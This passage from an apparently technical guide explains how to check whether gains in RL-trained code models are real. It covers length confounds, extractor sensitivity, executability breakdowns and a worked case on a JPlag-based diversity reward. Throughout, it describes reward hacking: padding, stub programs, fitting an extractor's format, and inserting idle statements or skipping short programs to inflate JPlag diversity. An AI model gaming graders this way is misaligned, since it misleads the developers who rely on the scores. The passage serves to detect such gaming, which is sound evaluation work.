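Real runs usually change both the shares and the scores. If the short band had risen to 55% and the long band to 72%, the overall score would be 68.6%. The gain at equal length would be 4.4 points using the old shares as weights and 2.6 points using the new ones, so a careful report gives both. The bands must also be narrow. If "long" means anything above 500 tokens, the long answers might average 600 tokens before training and 1,500 after, and the comparison would not be at equal length. But narrow bands hold few completions, which makes their scores less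 certain. With 100 completions per policy, the long band before training holds only 20, and its score of 70% has a 95% margin of error of about 20 points.

Pooling different problems causes a separate error, because hard problems tend to draw long answers. In *MolecularIQ* (2026), a chemistry benchmark, failed answers were much longer than successful ones for all ten of the best models. Suppose a policy writes 100 answers to an easy problem and 100 to a hard one:

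| Problem | Short answers | Passing | Long answers | Passing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 80 | 90% | 20 | 95% |
| Hard | 20 | 20% | 80 | 30% |
| Both | 100 | 76% | 100 | 43% |

Long answers do better on each problem, yet they look 33 points worse in the pooled figures. Matched pairs avoid this. For each completion from the trained policy, the developers find one from the starting policy that answers the same problem and has nearly the same length, say within 10%. They then count the pairs in which only the trained policy's program passes and compare that with the count in which only the starting policy's program passes. Completions without a match are excluded, so the result applies only to lengths that both policies produce.

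*To Think or Not to Think* (2026) measured the length of each answer relative to the correct answers to the same question. Accuracy stayed high at nearly all lengths on easy questions and stayed low on the hardest. On questions the model solved some of the time, accuracy peaked at or slightly below the average length of the correct answers and fell for shorter and longer answers. Matching by length therefore matters mainly for partly solvable problems, and averaging over a whole benchmark dilutes its effect.

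Regression uses all the completions instead of discarding the unmatched ones. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023), which compares training on AI feedback with training on human feedback, contains an early version. It fits a curve that predicts which of two answers a human rater will prefer from the ratio of their lengths, then uses the curve's prediction for answers of equal length.

Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, developed the idea for a chat benchmark of 805 prompts, on which GPT-4 Turbo compares each model's answer with a baseline answer. They model the chance that the judge prefers the new model's answer as

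P(win) = logistic(θ + φ · tanh(d/s) + ψ · γₓ)

The logistic function turns any number into a probability. The term θ is the model's general advantage over the baseline, d is the difference in length, s is the standard deviation of that difference, and γₓ describes how hard prompt x is for the baseline. The weights φ and ψ measure how strongly length and prompt difficulty affect this model's results. The tanh function flattens out, so a very large difference in length counts for little more than a large one. After fitting the regression, they set d to zero and average the predictions over all prompts.

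For example, with θ = −0.4, φ = 1 and no prompt term, a model whose answers are one standard deviation longer than the baseline's has a predicted win rate of logistic(−0.4 + 0.76), or 59%. At equal length, the predicted win rate is logistic(−0.4), or 40%.

Dubois and colleagues tested the correction by asking models to be concise or to give as much detail as possible. The raw win rate of a GPT-4 model ranged from 22.9% to 64.3% depending on the instruction, and the corrected rate from 41.9% to 51.6%. They also compared regression with simple strata, which average the win rate over answers longer than the baseline's and answers shorter than it:

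| Method | Correlation with rankings from human votes | Variation across length instructions | Points gained by truncating bad answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw win rate | 0.94 | 26% | 0.0 |
| Strata | 0.95 | 15% | 40.8 |
| Regression | 0.98 | 10% | 8.5 |

The last column shows the results of a deliberate attack. Dubois and colleagues cut GPT-4's answers to a few characters, except those that were clearly better than the baseline's and about as long. All the failures were then short, so both corrections treated them as an effect of length. Stratifying by length did worst because the few good answers had a length band to themselves, and that band counted for half of the score. Under regression, the attack gained 22.2 points at first, and the researchers reduced this to 8.5 by penalising large values of φ.

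A code policy could produce the same pattern without any attack if it writes a short stub when it cannot solve a problem and a full program when it can. A length correction would then attribute the stubs' low scores to their length rather than to the policy's failure to solve the problems.

The method, still used in 2026 by *SP^2DPO*, for example, does not remove all dependence on length. In *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024), changing only the length requested in the prompt moved one model's corrected win rate between 23% and 29%. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) notes that the correction also needs some long and some short answers from every model, and that the benchmark does not check for them. If a trained policy never writes short answers, grouping answers by length leaves a visibly empty group, whereas regression extends its curve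 into the gap without warning. The paper suggests prompting the model for the missing lengths.

Developers can use regression on code by replacing the judge's preference with pass or fail and including a term for each problem, one for the policy and one for length. The policy term then estimates the gain at equal length.

### When longer answers are how the policy improved

Dubois and colleagues treat length as an undesirable mediator, meaning that the model can affect the judge's verdict through length but should not. That makes sense for a judge that favours long answers. But when the grader runs tests and longer reasoning leads to better programs, comparing the policies at equal length subtracts a real improvement, so all 12 points in the first table could be a genuine gain.

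Pure padding would give a different pattern under a test suite. Suppose the policy adds filler to three quarters of its short answers and changes no program. Of every 100 answers, 60 move from the short band to the long one and still pass 50% of the time. The long band now contains 80 answers, of which 14 + 30 = 44 pass, or 55%. The overall score is still 54%, but the pass rate in the long band has fallen from 70% to 55%, so matching on length can also show a loss when no program got worse. Padding can produce the pattern in the first table only if the grader gives credit for length.

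Held-out tests can separate these cases, as long as the developers run them on all completions, without matching by length:

| Score used in training | Held-out tests | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Up 12 points | Up about 12 | Better programs, perhaps because of longer reasoning |
| Up 12 points | Up about 5 | Some better programs, and some credit for other traits |
| Up 12 points | No change | Credit for length or another surface trait, or programs fitted to weak training tests |

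The point changes are comparable only if the two sets of problems are about equally hard. An easier method is to keep the same problems and run more tests on the saved programs. For example, HumanEval+ has the same 164 problems as HumanEval, but *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026) reports that it has about 764 tests per problem instead of about 10. If a gain in an LLM judge's scores disappears under either suite, the judge was at fault. If a gain appears with the small suite and disappears with the large one, the policy has probably learned to pass a few weak tests.

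A gain on held-out tests is genuine regardless of any change in length, but the tests can't establish whether extra length caused it. That requires varying length deliberately. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* did this by training a 1.5-billion-parameter model on programming problems several times, changing only the strength of the length penalty. On HumanEval and on MBPP+, a benchmark of basic Python tasks, accuracy rose with average length, peaked and then declined. Below the peak, a comparison at equal length would therefore hide a real benefit of extra length. However, a length penalty can change more than length, as the TriviaQA results of Lamparth and colleagues showed.

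The researchers grouped each problem's sampled programs by their outputs on a set of test inputs and checked whether the largest group was correct. On MBPP+, the largest group was correct on more problems as answers got longer, even where the accuracy of single samples had levelled off or fallen. The decline beyond the peak therefore reflects samples that vary more, rather than a plain loss of ability. A developer who looks only at pass@1 would miss an improvement that a vote among several samples could use.

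Another experiment takes less compute because it needs no training. The developers prompt the starting policy to reason at greater length and measure it on the held-out tests. If it also reaches 66%, training has taught the policy to do by default what a sentence in the prompt could have achieved. If it stays near 54% at the same length as the trained policy, the trained policy is making better use of its tokens. Matching length is useful here as a measure of cost, because if the gain disappears at equal length, users are paying for extra tokens on every request to get it.

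### Finding which part of the completion grew

To find out where the extra text is, the developers can measure the length of the whole completion, the extracted code, and the code without comments and docstrings, using the same extractor and unit of length for both policies. For Python, parsing the code and printing it back from the syntax tree removes comments and extra blank lines. Docstrings survive this step because Python stores them as strings, so removing them requires a separate rule.

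| Whole completion | Extracted code | Code without comments | What to suspect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer | Same | Same | More reasoning or closing explanation |
| Longer | Longer | Same | Comments or docstrings |
| Longer | Longer | Longer | More thorough programs, or idle code |
| Same | Longer | Longer | Code has replaced prose |
| Same | Longer | Same | Comments have replaced prose |
| Shorter | Shorter | Shorter | More concise programs, or stubs |

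The first pattern rules out padding inside the program, but it doesn't show whether the text outside the program is useful reasoning or filler. Measuring the text before and after the code block separately helps, because text after the block cannot have improved the program above it. The third pattern is the hardest to interpret. A longer program may handle empty lists and negative numbers that the old one ignored, or it may contain functions that nothing calls. A coverage tool records which lines run during the tests, so it can count the lines that don't. That count will include error handling that no test triggers, so someone has to read a sample of the code.

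Length checks should look for shrinking code as well as padding. In *Reinforcement learning to improve large language model-based automated code compliance systems* (2026), researchers trained a model to write outlines of programs that check building rules. When they removed the rewards for syntax and length, the model collapsed after about 1,000 steps of GRPO. It produced broken function definitions and very short outputs in which a single function contained only `pass`. A check for padding alone would have missed these short outputs.

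Average length can hide a collapse into very short programs. If every program is 20 lines long before training, and afterwards half are 2-line stubs and half are 38-line programs padded with code that does nothing, the average is still 20. Changes in different parts of the output can also cancel out, for example when a policy drops 100 words of reasoning and adds 100 words of comments. Reporting the median length, the shortest and longest tenths, and the share of programs with fewer than three statements would expose the stubs. Comparing lengths problem by problem, and separately for programs that pass and fail, would also expose them.

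This method needs a syntax tree to measure length without comments, so it can't measure code that does not parse. If 40% of the programs fail to parse before training and 5% afterwards, the average lengths before and after training cover different selections of programs. The developers should then compare the lengths of parseable programs on the same problems and report separately how many programs they left out.

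Length is also a weak sign of broken code. Fetanat tested how well three simple measurements distinguish the judge-trained model's damaged answers from the base model's answers. Each score is the probability that a random damaged answer ranks above a random base-model answer, with ties counted as half, so chance is 50%. Output length and the share of the answer that was code each scored 67%, and a plain check for parse failure scored 83%.

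### Counting where programs fail

The executability check follows each completion through five stages and reports the share of all completions that survive each one:

| Stage | How to check it | Typical failure | Could another extractor or test set-up rescue it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One code block | Count the blocks | No fence, or two alternative programs | Usually |
| Parses | Run the language's parser | A surplus bracket | Only if the extractor cut the code badly |
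| Loads | Execute the file without calling its functions | A missing import | Sometimes |
| Runs | Call the required function on the test inputs | A crash, a time-out or the wrong function name | Only the wrong name |
| Passes | Compare the outputs | A wrong answer | No |

A simple example combines the first four stages into one, "runnable". Before training, 60% of completions are runnable and 70% of those are correct, so the pass rate is 0.60 × 0.70 = 42%. After training, 95% are runnable and still 70% of those are correct, so the pass rate is 0.95 × 0.70 = 66.5%. The entire 24.5-point gain comes from producing runnable output.

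Whether this counts as a genuine gain depends on why the other 40% did not run. Suppose that 25 of every 100 old completions lacked a code fence and 15 had syntax errors. A lenient extractor recovers the 25, so 85% of the old completions become runnable. If 70% of those are correct, the old pass rate rises to 59.5%. If lenient extraction recovers nothing more from the trained policy, the gain shrinks to 7 points. The other 17.5 points came from learning to write the fence, so they disappear with the lenient extractor. The remaining 7 points are a genuine gain in reliability because they came from fewer syntax errors, which an extractor cannot repair.

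Saying that the programs "were 70% correct before and after" is riskier than it looks, because the two figures describe different programs. Pan and Pan (2026), in *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation*, give a formula for what happens when researchers score only part of their data. Let C be 1 for a completion that they keep and 0 otherwise, and let A be 1 for a success. Then

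success rate among kept completions − success rate among all = Cov(A, C) / P(C = 1)

Here Cov is the covariance, the average of A × C minus the product of the averages of A and C. Before training, the average of A × C is 0.42, because every program that passes also runs. The covariance is 0.42 − 0.42 × 0.60 = 0.168, and dividing by 0.60 gives 0.28. Keeping only runnable code therefore raises the measured success rate by 28 points. After training, the same calculation gives 3.5 points. The difference between these two increases is the 24.5-point gain, which the filtered success rate does not show.

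Pan and Pan study whether a model's written reasoning reflects how it reached its answer. On 1,000 arithmetic tasks, scoring only the correctly answered ones raised one model's result by 7.4 points. The number of operations in the task, a rough measure of difficulty, accounted for 42.8% of that difference. Pan and Pan recommend scoring every task whenever possible. This is always possible with code, because a program that does not run can count as a failure.

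The filter can also hide a change in the programs themselves. Of the 60 attempts in every 100 that were already runnable, 42 passed, or 70%. Suppose that training raises this to 48, or 80%. Another 35 attempts, on harder problems, now run for the first time, and on average 18.5 of them pass, or 53%. The pass rate for runnable code is then 66.5 out of 95, which is still 70%, even though the policy improved on the attempts that were already runnable. Comparing pass rates problem by problem would reveal the improvement.

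Fetanat's results provide a real case in the other direction:

| Model | Answers that parse | Answers that pass the tests | Passing, among those that parse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 99.6% | 33.7% | 33.9% |
| Trained on test results | 37.0% | 12.4% | 33.5% |
| Trained on a judge's verdicts | 33.1% | 11.4% | 34.5% |

The last column again compares different sets of programs, so it does not establish that the two damaged models lost only the ability to write valid syntax. For 105 of the 421 problems, none of the judge-trained model's 128 answers parsed, so those problems do not contribute to its 34.5%. Its parseable answers were also shorter than its broken ones, with a median of 181 characters against 298, which suggests that they came from easier problems. If so, the model may have got worse in other ways too.

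Drawing the line between stages can matter as much as the selection. Jing, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *RLPF*, used GRPO to train Qwen3-32B to rewrite slow programs in six languages so that they run faster. On 306 test tasks, the number of correct programs rose from 34 to 167. The paper counts the failures in two ways:

| Result on 306 tasks | First count, before | First count, after | Second count, before | Second count, after |
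|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failed to compile or run | 272 | 139 | 225 | 90 |
| Got past both stages | 34 | 167 | 81 | 216 |
| Correct, among those | 100% | 100% | 42% | 77% |

By the first count, the entire gain came from producing runnable code. But that count has no category for programs that run and give a wrong answer, although the paper describes such programs, so its failures must include them. The second count allows for both wrong answers and time-outs. By that count, about 26 of the 43 points gained came from more programs running and about 17 from more of those being correct, if the overlap between the two effects is divided equally. A breakdown is therefore hard to interpret unless the paper defines each stage and specifies where wrong answers and time-outs are counted.

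The second count also shows how selection can exaggerate the difference between two rewards. Jing and colleagues trained one policy for correctness alone, and 246 of its programs compiled and ran, of which 62% were correct. For the policy trained for correctness and speed, 216 programs compiled and ran, of which 77% were correct. The difference is 15 points among programs that ran, but 4.6 points over all 306 tasks, where the pass rates were 50.0% and 54.6%.

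Part of the gain may be specific to the benchmark. Each answer had to be a complete replacement file inside a structured wrapper, and Jing and colleagues attribute most of the improvement to programs that match this format and compile. Correctness changed little on EffiBench-X, a separate benchmark not used in training. The 306 tasks were new to the policy, but they used the same prompt and grader as the training tasks, so results on them could not show whether the gain was specific to the benchmark.

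The share of programs that run does not measure how many behave wrongly. *Compilation Is Not Correctness* (2026) examined programs for industrial controllers, which read sensors and set outputs in a repeating cycle. Of the 1,505 programs that five models wrote, 157 compiled but behaved wrongly. The researchers also checked the same programs' outputs at different frequencies, from every cycle to only the last one, to find how many of these failures less frequent checks would miss.

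### Re-scoring the same outputs with another extractor

The check for markup keeps the saved completions and changes only the program that finds the code in them. Because nobody samples new answers, any change in the score comes from the extractor. Kowalczuk, Weißl and colleagues (2026), in *CodeTransBenchmark*, did this with eight models that translate programs from one language to another. The table gives the percentage of translations that passed their tests for four of the models:

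| Extractor | Codestral | Dolphin-Mixtral | Mixtral | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removes fence marks only | 23.7 | 24.4 | 15.6 | 11.3 |
| Also removes common opening phrases | 53.3 | 26.0 | 21.5 | 17.4 |
| Expects one exact fenced format | 53.6 | 25.3 | 5.4 | 0.0 |
| Scores each line as code or prose | 56.3 | 27.5 | 23.1 | 17.9 |

Codestral passes slightly less often than Dolphin-Mixtral with the first extractor and twice as often with the last. Llama 3 scores zero under the exact format because it writes an introduction where the extractor expects code. These differences appeared without any reinforcement learning on the extractor's rules. A policy trained against one extractor for hundreds of steps has many chances to learn its format.

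Checking a trained policy requires scoring both it and the base policy with a strict extractor and a lenient one. If the gain appears only with the strict extractor, the policy has learned the format. If the gain is about the same with both, format does not explain it. If the gain is larger with the lenient extractor, the trained policy's markup is hiding some of its progress. Something similar happened in *Corrective Diffusion Language Models* (2025), where a diffusion model fine-tuned to correct its own code often wrote a markdown fence into the blank first line of a function body. This narrowed its measured lead over the base model.

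Fetanat used the check to rule out extraction as the cause of the broken programs. With the original extractor, which takes the last fenced block, 33.10% of the judge-trained model's answers parsed. When an answer was accepted if any of its blocks parsed, the figure was 33.12%. Both extractors relied on fences, but a more lenient extractor could not remove the most common fault, an extra bracket inside the code.

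Lenient extractors can distort results too. The one in *NovelAPIBench* (2026) works as follows:

1. Remove the reasoning.
2. Take the longest block that is marked as Python and parses.
3. If there is none, take the longest block of any kind that parses.
4. If that fails too, try to parse a single unclosed block, or the whole answer if it has no fence.
5. If nothing has worked, repeat the steps on the text after the last repetition of the prompt's instruction, and otherwise count the answer as empty.

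This recovers many usable programs, but it skips broken blocks whenever another block parses, which can make the policy's syntax look better than it is. It also favours the longest candidate, so it could select a padded program over a concise one. An extractor that accepted whichever block passed the tests would be worse. If each block has an independent 50% chance of passing, an answer with three alternative programs would pass 87.5% of the time. The extractor should therefore choose one block before any test runs.

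Markdown itself causes some failures. A program that contains three backticks, for instance in a docstring with a usage example, needs a longer outer fence, or the block will end early. *LatentMD* (2026) prompted models for text with such inner backticks. Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-27B used an outer fence of three backticks every time, and Qwen3-32B did so in at least 99% of its answers. An extractor that stops at the first closing fence would truncate such a program and record a syntax error that the policy did not make.

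Recording how the extractor found each program makes these cases easy to count. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* records the method for every answer, to separate formatting failures from reasoning failures. When models had to put their code inside JSON, they often encoded the line breaks twice. Pass rates were close to zero until the extractor corrected this.

An LLM judge that reads the whole completion has no extractor to vary, but developers can have it grade the extracted code alone and compare the scores. Fetanat used saved verdicts to check whether surrounding text influenced the judge. The judge accepted 61% of the judge-trained model's broken programs when they came with almost no surrounding text, and 31% when they came with more than 40 characters. Persuasive explanations therefore probably didn't cause the judge's mistakes, although the group with more text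 contained only 216 answers.

A complete check changes both the extractor and the grader, because changing only the extractor leaves the tests the same. *Beyond Pass Rate* (2026) extracted the code from each answer and submitted it to LeetCode, a programming exercise website with its own hidden tests. LeetCode labels each submission as accepted, wrong answer, compile error, runtime error, or over the time or memory limit. These labels provide most of the executability breakdown, using a grader the researchers did not build. They also kept the raw answers, so anyone with access to those answers could repeat the extraction with different rules.

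## A worked case: a diversity reward and the checks made on it

Users who can run tests often sample many programs for a problem and keep one that passes. Near-copies add little because they tend to share the same bugs. Training on test results alone can produce more of them, since it raises the probability of whatever already passes. *Beyond pass@k*, by Florian Le Bronnec and three colleagues, adds a reward for programs that differ from one another. A policy might earn this reward with code that does nothing or odd formatting, so the researchers checked for this in several ways.

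The study claims that the trained policies' programs pass more often and are more varied. These claims need different checks, because padding could make programs look more varied but could not make them pass. A misleading rise in the pass rate would have to come from the tests or the extractor.

### How the reward works

The diversity score comes from the plagiarism detector JPlag, which converts each program into a sequence of tokens. These differ from a language model's tokens in that they stand for constructs such as loops, assignments and function calls, and leave out names, comments and layout. JPlag then finds runs of tokens that occur in both programs, ignoring those shorter than a minimum length, which the researchers set to five. The similarity is twice the number of matched tokens divided by the total number of tokens in the two programs. If programs of 20 and 30 tokens have 15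 matched tokens, the similarity is (2 × 15)/50, or 0.6.

The diversity D of a group is 1 minus the average similarity over all pairs. The reward for the whole group is

R = number of correct programs + λD

where λ is the weight on diversity. To divide the diversity term among the programs, the researchers calculate how much the group's diversity would change if each one were missing:

Aᵢ = D(all programs) − D(all programs except i)

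Suppose a group has three near-copies with a similarity of 0.9 to each other, and a fourth program with a similarity of 0.3 to each of them. The average similarity over the six pairs is 0.6, so D is 0.4. Without the fourth program, D would be 0.1, so that program's advantage is +0.3. Without one of the copies, D would be 0.5, so each copy has an advantage of −0.1.

For a group of n programs, the formula simplifies to

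Aᵢ = 2(S − sᵢ)/(n − 2)

where S is the average similarity over all pairs and sᵢ is program i's average similarity to the others. Most of the runs used groups of 32, so the diversity advantages of two programs can differ by at most 1/15. Even with a λ of 6, the largest value the researchers tried, the difference is at most 0.4. A correct program adds 1 to the other term of the reward and a wrong one adds nothing. If the training code adds the two terms as written, a failing program therefore cannot overtake a passing one by being unusual.

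But failing programs earn the diversity reward too. When all 32 programs pass, or all fail, diversity alone determines the update, as the docstring bonus did in the earlier example. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026), which trains models to give varied answers, avoids part of this problem by rewarding diversity only in answers above a quality threshold. It also penalizes excessive length and faulty formatting.

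### Large gains on one benchmark

The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B and Olmo3-7B on three sets of problems. MBPP ("Mostly Basic Python Problems") has short beginner tasks, with 374 for training and 500 for testing. Code-Contest and TACO contain competition problems, and the researchers used 1,000 training problems from each. They sampled 200 programs for every test problem. In the table, the first number in each cell is for training on correctness alone and the second is for training with the diversity reward added:

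| Benchmark and model | pass@1 | pass@10 | pass@100 | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP, Qwen3-4B | 72.4 → 93.2 | 82.4 → 98.9 | 86.8 → 99.3 | 0.30 → 0.82 |
| MBPP, Qwen3-8B | 79.1 → 90.0 | 88.0 → 98.5 | 90.8 → 99.2 | 0.31 → 0.93 |
| MBPP, Olmo3-7B | 64.8 → 71.6 | 84.1 → 95.0 | 91.9 → 98.2 | 0.56 → 0.87 |
| Code-Contest, Qwen3-4B | 16.8 → 17.8 | 31.5 → 35.3 | 39.6 → 46.2 | 0.40 → 0.52 |
| Code-Contest, Qwen3-8B | 17.4 → 20.3 | 33.5 → 35.8 | 45.6 → 47.7 | 0.37 → 0.47 |
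| Code-Contest, Olmo3-7B | 14.5 → 14.3 | 29.0 → 30.1 | 41.2 → 41.2 | 0.47 → 0.50 |
| TACO, Qwen3-4B | 24.0 → 27.4 | 39.8 → 46.7 | 48.9 → 60.2 | 0.36 → 0.64 |
| TACO, Qwen3-8B | 29.2 → 30.3 | 48.2 → 55.5 | 58.5 → 68.7 | 0.34 → 0.70 |
| TACO, Olmo3-7B | 26.3 → 26.0 | 45.5 → 46.5 | 58.0 → 58.9 | 0.43 → 0.55 |

The gains on MBPP are so large that Qwen3-4B's pass@1 with the diversity reward exceeds its pass@100 after training on correctness alone. On the competition problems, pass@1 changed by between −0.3 and +3.4 points. The two Qwen models gained up to 11 points in pass@100, but Olmo gained almost nothing at any sample size.

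Training with the diversity reward raised pass@1 above the untrained models' level on 48.4% of problems and lowered it on 28.7%. Training on correctness alone raised it on 45.5% and lowered it on only 13.5%. These percentages pool all models and benchmarks, and 1,500 of the 2,745 comparisons come from MBPP.

The study also compares its reward with two methods that train for pass@k directly. Pass@k-RLVR gives a program credit only if the group would have had no success without it. PKPO averages this kind of credit over all subsets of k programs. Neither method uses a diversity reward, but both usually produced more varied programs than training on correctness alone. On Code-Contest with Olmo, PKPO reached a pass@100 of 45.0, higher than the 41.2 in the table.

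### Luck in the problems, the runs and the tuning

A paired bootstrap tests whether a gain depends on which problems were in the test set. It draws many new test sets from the original, allowing repeats, and compares two policies on the same problems each time. Of the 27 pass rates with the diversity reward, 16 were significantly higher than those of all three other methods. These 16 include all nine on MBPP but none for Olmo on competition problems.

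The bootstrap cannot account for luck in training, because each policy in the main comparison comes from a single run. The researchers therefore trained Qwen3-4B five times with different random seeds on two of the benchmarks. The table gives the mean and standard deviation for three of the methods:

| Measure | Correctness only | PKPO | Diversity reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP, pass@1 | 72.3 ± 1.6 | 79.0 ± 8.0 | 89.8 ± 7.5 |
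| MBPP, pass@10 | 82.7 ± 0.5 | 92.4 ± 6.0 | 97.3 ± 3.7 |
| TACO, pass@1 | 25.2 ± 1.4 | 20.6 ± 1.4 | 26.5 ± 2.4 |
| TACO, pass@10 | 40.8 ± 1.2 | 42.3 ± 1.1 | 46.7 ± 1.4 |

On MBPP, the average gain in pass@1 over correctness-only training is 17.5 points, compared with 20.8 in the main results. This is about five times its standard error, so luck in training does not explain it. The lead over PKPO is less certain. The PKPO run in the main results was a poor one, and the lead falls from 20.7 points there to 10.8 in pass@1, and from 12.4 to 4.9 in pass@10, where it is about one and a half standard errors.

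The TACO results show why the bootstrap was not enough. The single-run gain of 3.4 points in pass@1 was significant under the bootstrap, but the average gain over five seeds is 1.3 points, about one standard error. The 5.9-point gain in pass@10 is well supported.

Tuning might also favour the new method. The researchers tried four values of λ on MBPP and five on each of the other benchmarks, and kept the one with the best pass@10 on validation problems. Each extra value is another chance of a lucky run, and the other methods had no such weight to tune. However, the researchers chose the learning rate and similar settings to suit correctness-only training. Tuning is unlikely to explain an average gain of 17.5 points over five seeds on MBPP, but it could explain some of the small gains on Code-Contest, where each setting had only one run. Giving every method the same number of tuning runs,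 then retraining the chosen versions with new seeds, would test this.

### Checks for superficial variety

The most important protection is part of the design, which gives JPlag only the code. The sandbox that runs the programs extracts this code from the raw completion, according to ByteDance's *MBPP* documentation page. Reasoning, markdown and closing remarks therefore cannot earn the diversity reward directly, and neither can comments.

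*Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning* (2025) measured diversity over the text of the responses, without this protection. When it rewarded diversity in all responses, or only in wrong ones, responses became far longer and test performance fell severely. Rewarding diversity only in correct responses contained the problem. Le Bronnec and colleagues also reward diversity in all responses, so extraction may have prevented the same result in their work.

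The study checked length by plotting its distribution for each method and benchmark, once for the raw completions and once for the extracted code. The distributions are broadly similar, which rules out large-scale padding inside or outside the program. However, the study has no length-matched comparison and no count of code without comments, so it could have missed changes that cancel out in the total length, such as statements that do nothing replacing comments.

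The variety might also come from failures, since there are many more ways to be wrong than right. The researchers therefore measured diversity again among correct programs only. For Qwen3-4B on MBPP, it was 0.81 with the diversity reward and 0.28 without it, both close to the values for all programs. This rules out varied failures as the explanation for the MBPP result, but the variety could still come from idle code in programs that work.

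In a separate run, the researchers removed the correctness term and trained Qwen3-4B on diversity alone. Diversity rose quickly and the pass rate collapsed. This shows that a policy can earn a high diversity reward from JPlag without solving problems, and that the gains in the main runs also depended on the test results. The paper does not describe the programs from this run. Reading a sample would be worthwhile, because the main runs might contain milder forms of any tricks found there.

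The last check tested whether more randomness could produce the same gains. Sampling temperature controls how often a model picks less likely tokens, so raising it also makes programs more varied. Raising it from 1 to 2 for the correctness-only policy increased diversity from 0.30 to 0.42 and pass@100 from 90.0 to 92.4, but lowered pass@1. The policy trained for diversity had reached 0.82 and 99.3 at a temperature of 1, so more random sampling after training did not reproduce the result. Encouraging randomness during training did not help either. In a shorter experiment, pass@1 was 74.3 with a bonus for less predictable output and 75.1 without it.

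### What JPlag counts as different

For a second measure of variety, the researchers linked any two programs with a similarity above 0.7 and treated each linked group as a cluster. They then calculated the effective number of clusters,

exp(−Σ pᵣ log pᵣ)

where pᵣ is the share of programs in cluster r. Ten clusters of equal size count as 10. If half of 200 programs are in one cluster and each of the rest is alone, the effective number is 20.

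| Model and training | MBPP, correct programs | MBPP, all programs | Code-Contest, all programs | TACO, all programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, correctness only | 15.4 | 17.0 | 2.7 | 4.6 |
| Qwen3-4B, diversity reward | 18.7 | 19.2 | 11.5 | 38.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, correctness only | 17.4 | 19.0 | 2.6 | 2.8 |
| Qwen3-8B, diversity reward | 81.2 | 90.6 | 8.5 | 35.2 |
| Olmo3-7B, correctness only | 13.2 | 22.3 | 5.7 | 8.6 |
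| Olmo3-7B, diversity reward | 18.6 | 28.7 | 12.9 | 12.0 |

With the diversity reward, Qwen3-8B's correct solutions to an average MBPP problem form about 81 effective clusters. Beginner tasks are very unlikely to have close to 81 different methods of solution. *DivAlgo* (Jangra and Muresan, 2026) used a network trained to recognise algorithmic similarity to estimate the number of distinct algorithms among solutions to competition problems. Human solutions scored 14.27 on average, and 50 solutions from the best of 24 models scored 4.84. These scores are only loosely comparable with the 81 clusters because the measure and problems are different. A measure of the same family in *Beyond pass@k*, based on a general code-embedding network, rose only from 1.24 to 2.71 for Qwen3-8B on MBPP.

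Le Bronnec and colleagues do not claim that each cluster is a separate algorithm, and they acknowledge that JPlag can give a low similarity score to two programs that use the same algorithm. They chose JPlag because it resists superficial edits, whereas *Can Code Evaluation Metrics Detect Code Plagiarism?* (2026) describes it as capturing mainly lexical and surface-level similarity. Each description is accurate for some edits. Renaming a variable leaves the token sequence unchanged, but adding a statement or swapping two branches changes it.

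Idle statements are especially effective because JPlag ignores short matches. Two identical 20-token programs have a similarity of 1. With a minimum match of five tokens, adding three one-token idle statements to one program, after tokens 5, 10 and 15, leaves four matching runs of five tokens, and the similarity is still 40/43, or 0.93. Adding four instead, after tokens 4, 8, 12 and 16, leaves runs of only four tokens, which JPlag ignores, so the similarity falls to 0. The altered program is only a fifth longer, which would be hard to see in a plot of overlapping length distributions.

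Students can already get this effect with little effort by using software. *Mossad* (2020) describes a program that disguises copied code by inserting statements, and its disguised copies had an average JPlag similarity of 10%. *Evaluating Software Plagiarism Detection in the Age of AI* (Sağlam and Schmid, 2025) tested such attacks on six sets of Java and C++ assignments. Inserting dead statements reduced the median similarity between a program and its copy to 5–20%. If every pair in a group scored that low, the group's diversity would be 0.80 to 0.95, about the same as that of the policies trained for diversity on MBPP. However, the assignment programs were much longer than MBPP solutions, and the attack inserted far more code than would be consistent with the length plots.

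JPlag has an option that removes dead code before the comparison. In Sağlam and Schmid's tests, it restored the median similarity for Java to at least 97%. But JPlag's documentation lists the option only for Java and C++, and Le Bronnec and colleagues trained on Python.

Restructuring a program can lower similarity without adding much length. *Same Same But Different* (2025) lists changes that preserve a program's behaviour, such as negating a condition and swapping its branches, replacing a `for` loop with a `while` loop, or storing an intermediate result in a variable. Removing dead code does not undo these changes. Some of this variety may be useful to a student, but it would not help a user who wants programs that fail in different ways.

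Very short programs are another problem because JPlag skips any program with fewer tokens than its minimum match. In *Clustering MOOC Programming Solutions to Diversify Their Presentation to Students*, Artser, Tigina and colleagues (2024) ran JPlag on student solutions to 867 Python tasks with a minimum of 12 tokens. It processed every solution for only 46 of the tasks and none for 387, mostly because of this rule. The lower minimum of five in *Beyond pass@k* should make skipping much rarer, but a function with a single `return` line might still fall below it. *Beyond pass@k* does not specify what similarity a skipped program receives. If it is 0, even exact copies would count as completely different.

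The cluster table contains a hint of this. After training on correctness alone, MBPP solutions form 17 to 22 effective clusters, while solutions to competition problems form 3 to 9. One would expect the reverse, because longer programs can differ in more ways. If the solutions to 8% of MBPP problems were too short to compare, each of the 200 programs per problem would form its own cluster. If the solutions to every other problem formed one cluster, the average would be 0.08 × 200 + 0.92 × 1, or about 17. Other explanations are possible, but if this one is right, a policy could increase its diversity reward by writing code too short to compare, and a check for padding would not detect it.

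Three experiments on the saved programs would settle most of this:

- Comparing each program with an exact copy of itself would reveal the short-program problem, because any similarity below 1 is an error.
- Removing idle code and repeating the comparison would show how much of the diversity came from it. Artser and colleagues built a tool for Python that does this and also standardises names and assignments.
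- Grouping the correct programs with a measure like that of Jangra and Muresan would give a better estimate of how many methods the policy uses.

If diversity fell sharply in the first two experiments, the claim about variety would weaken. The higher pass rates would still need an explanation.

### Why pass@1 might have risen

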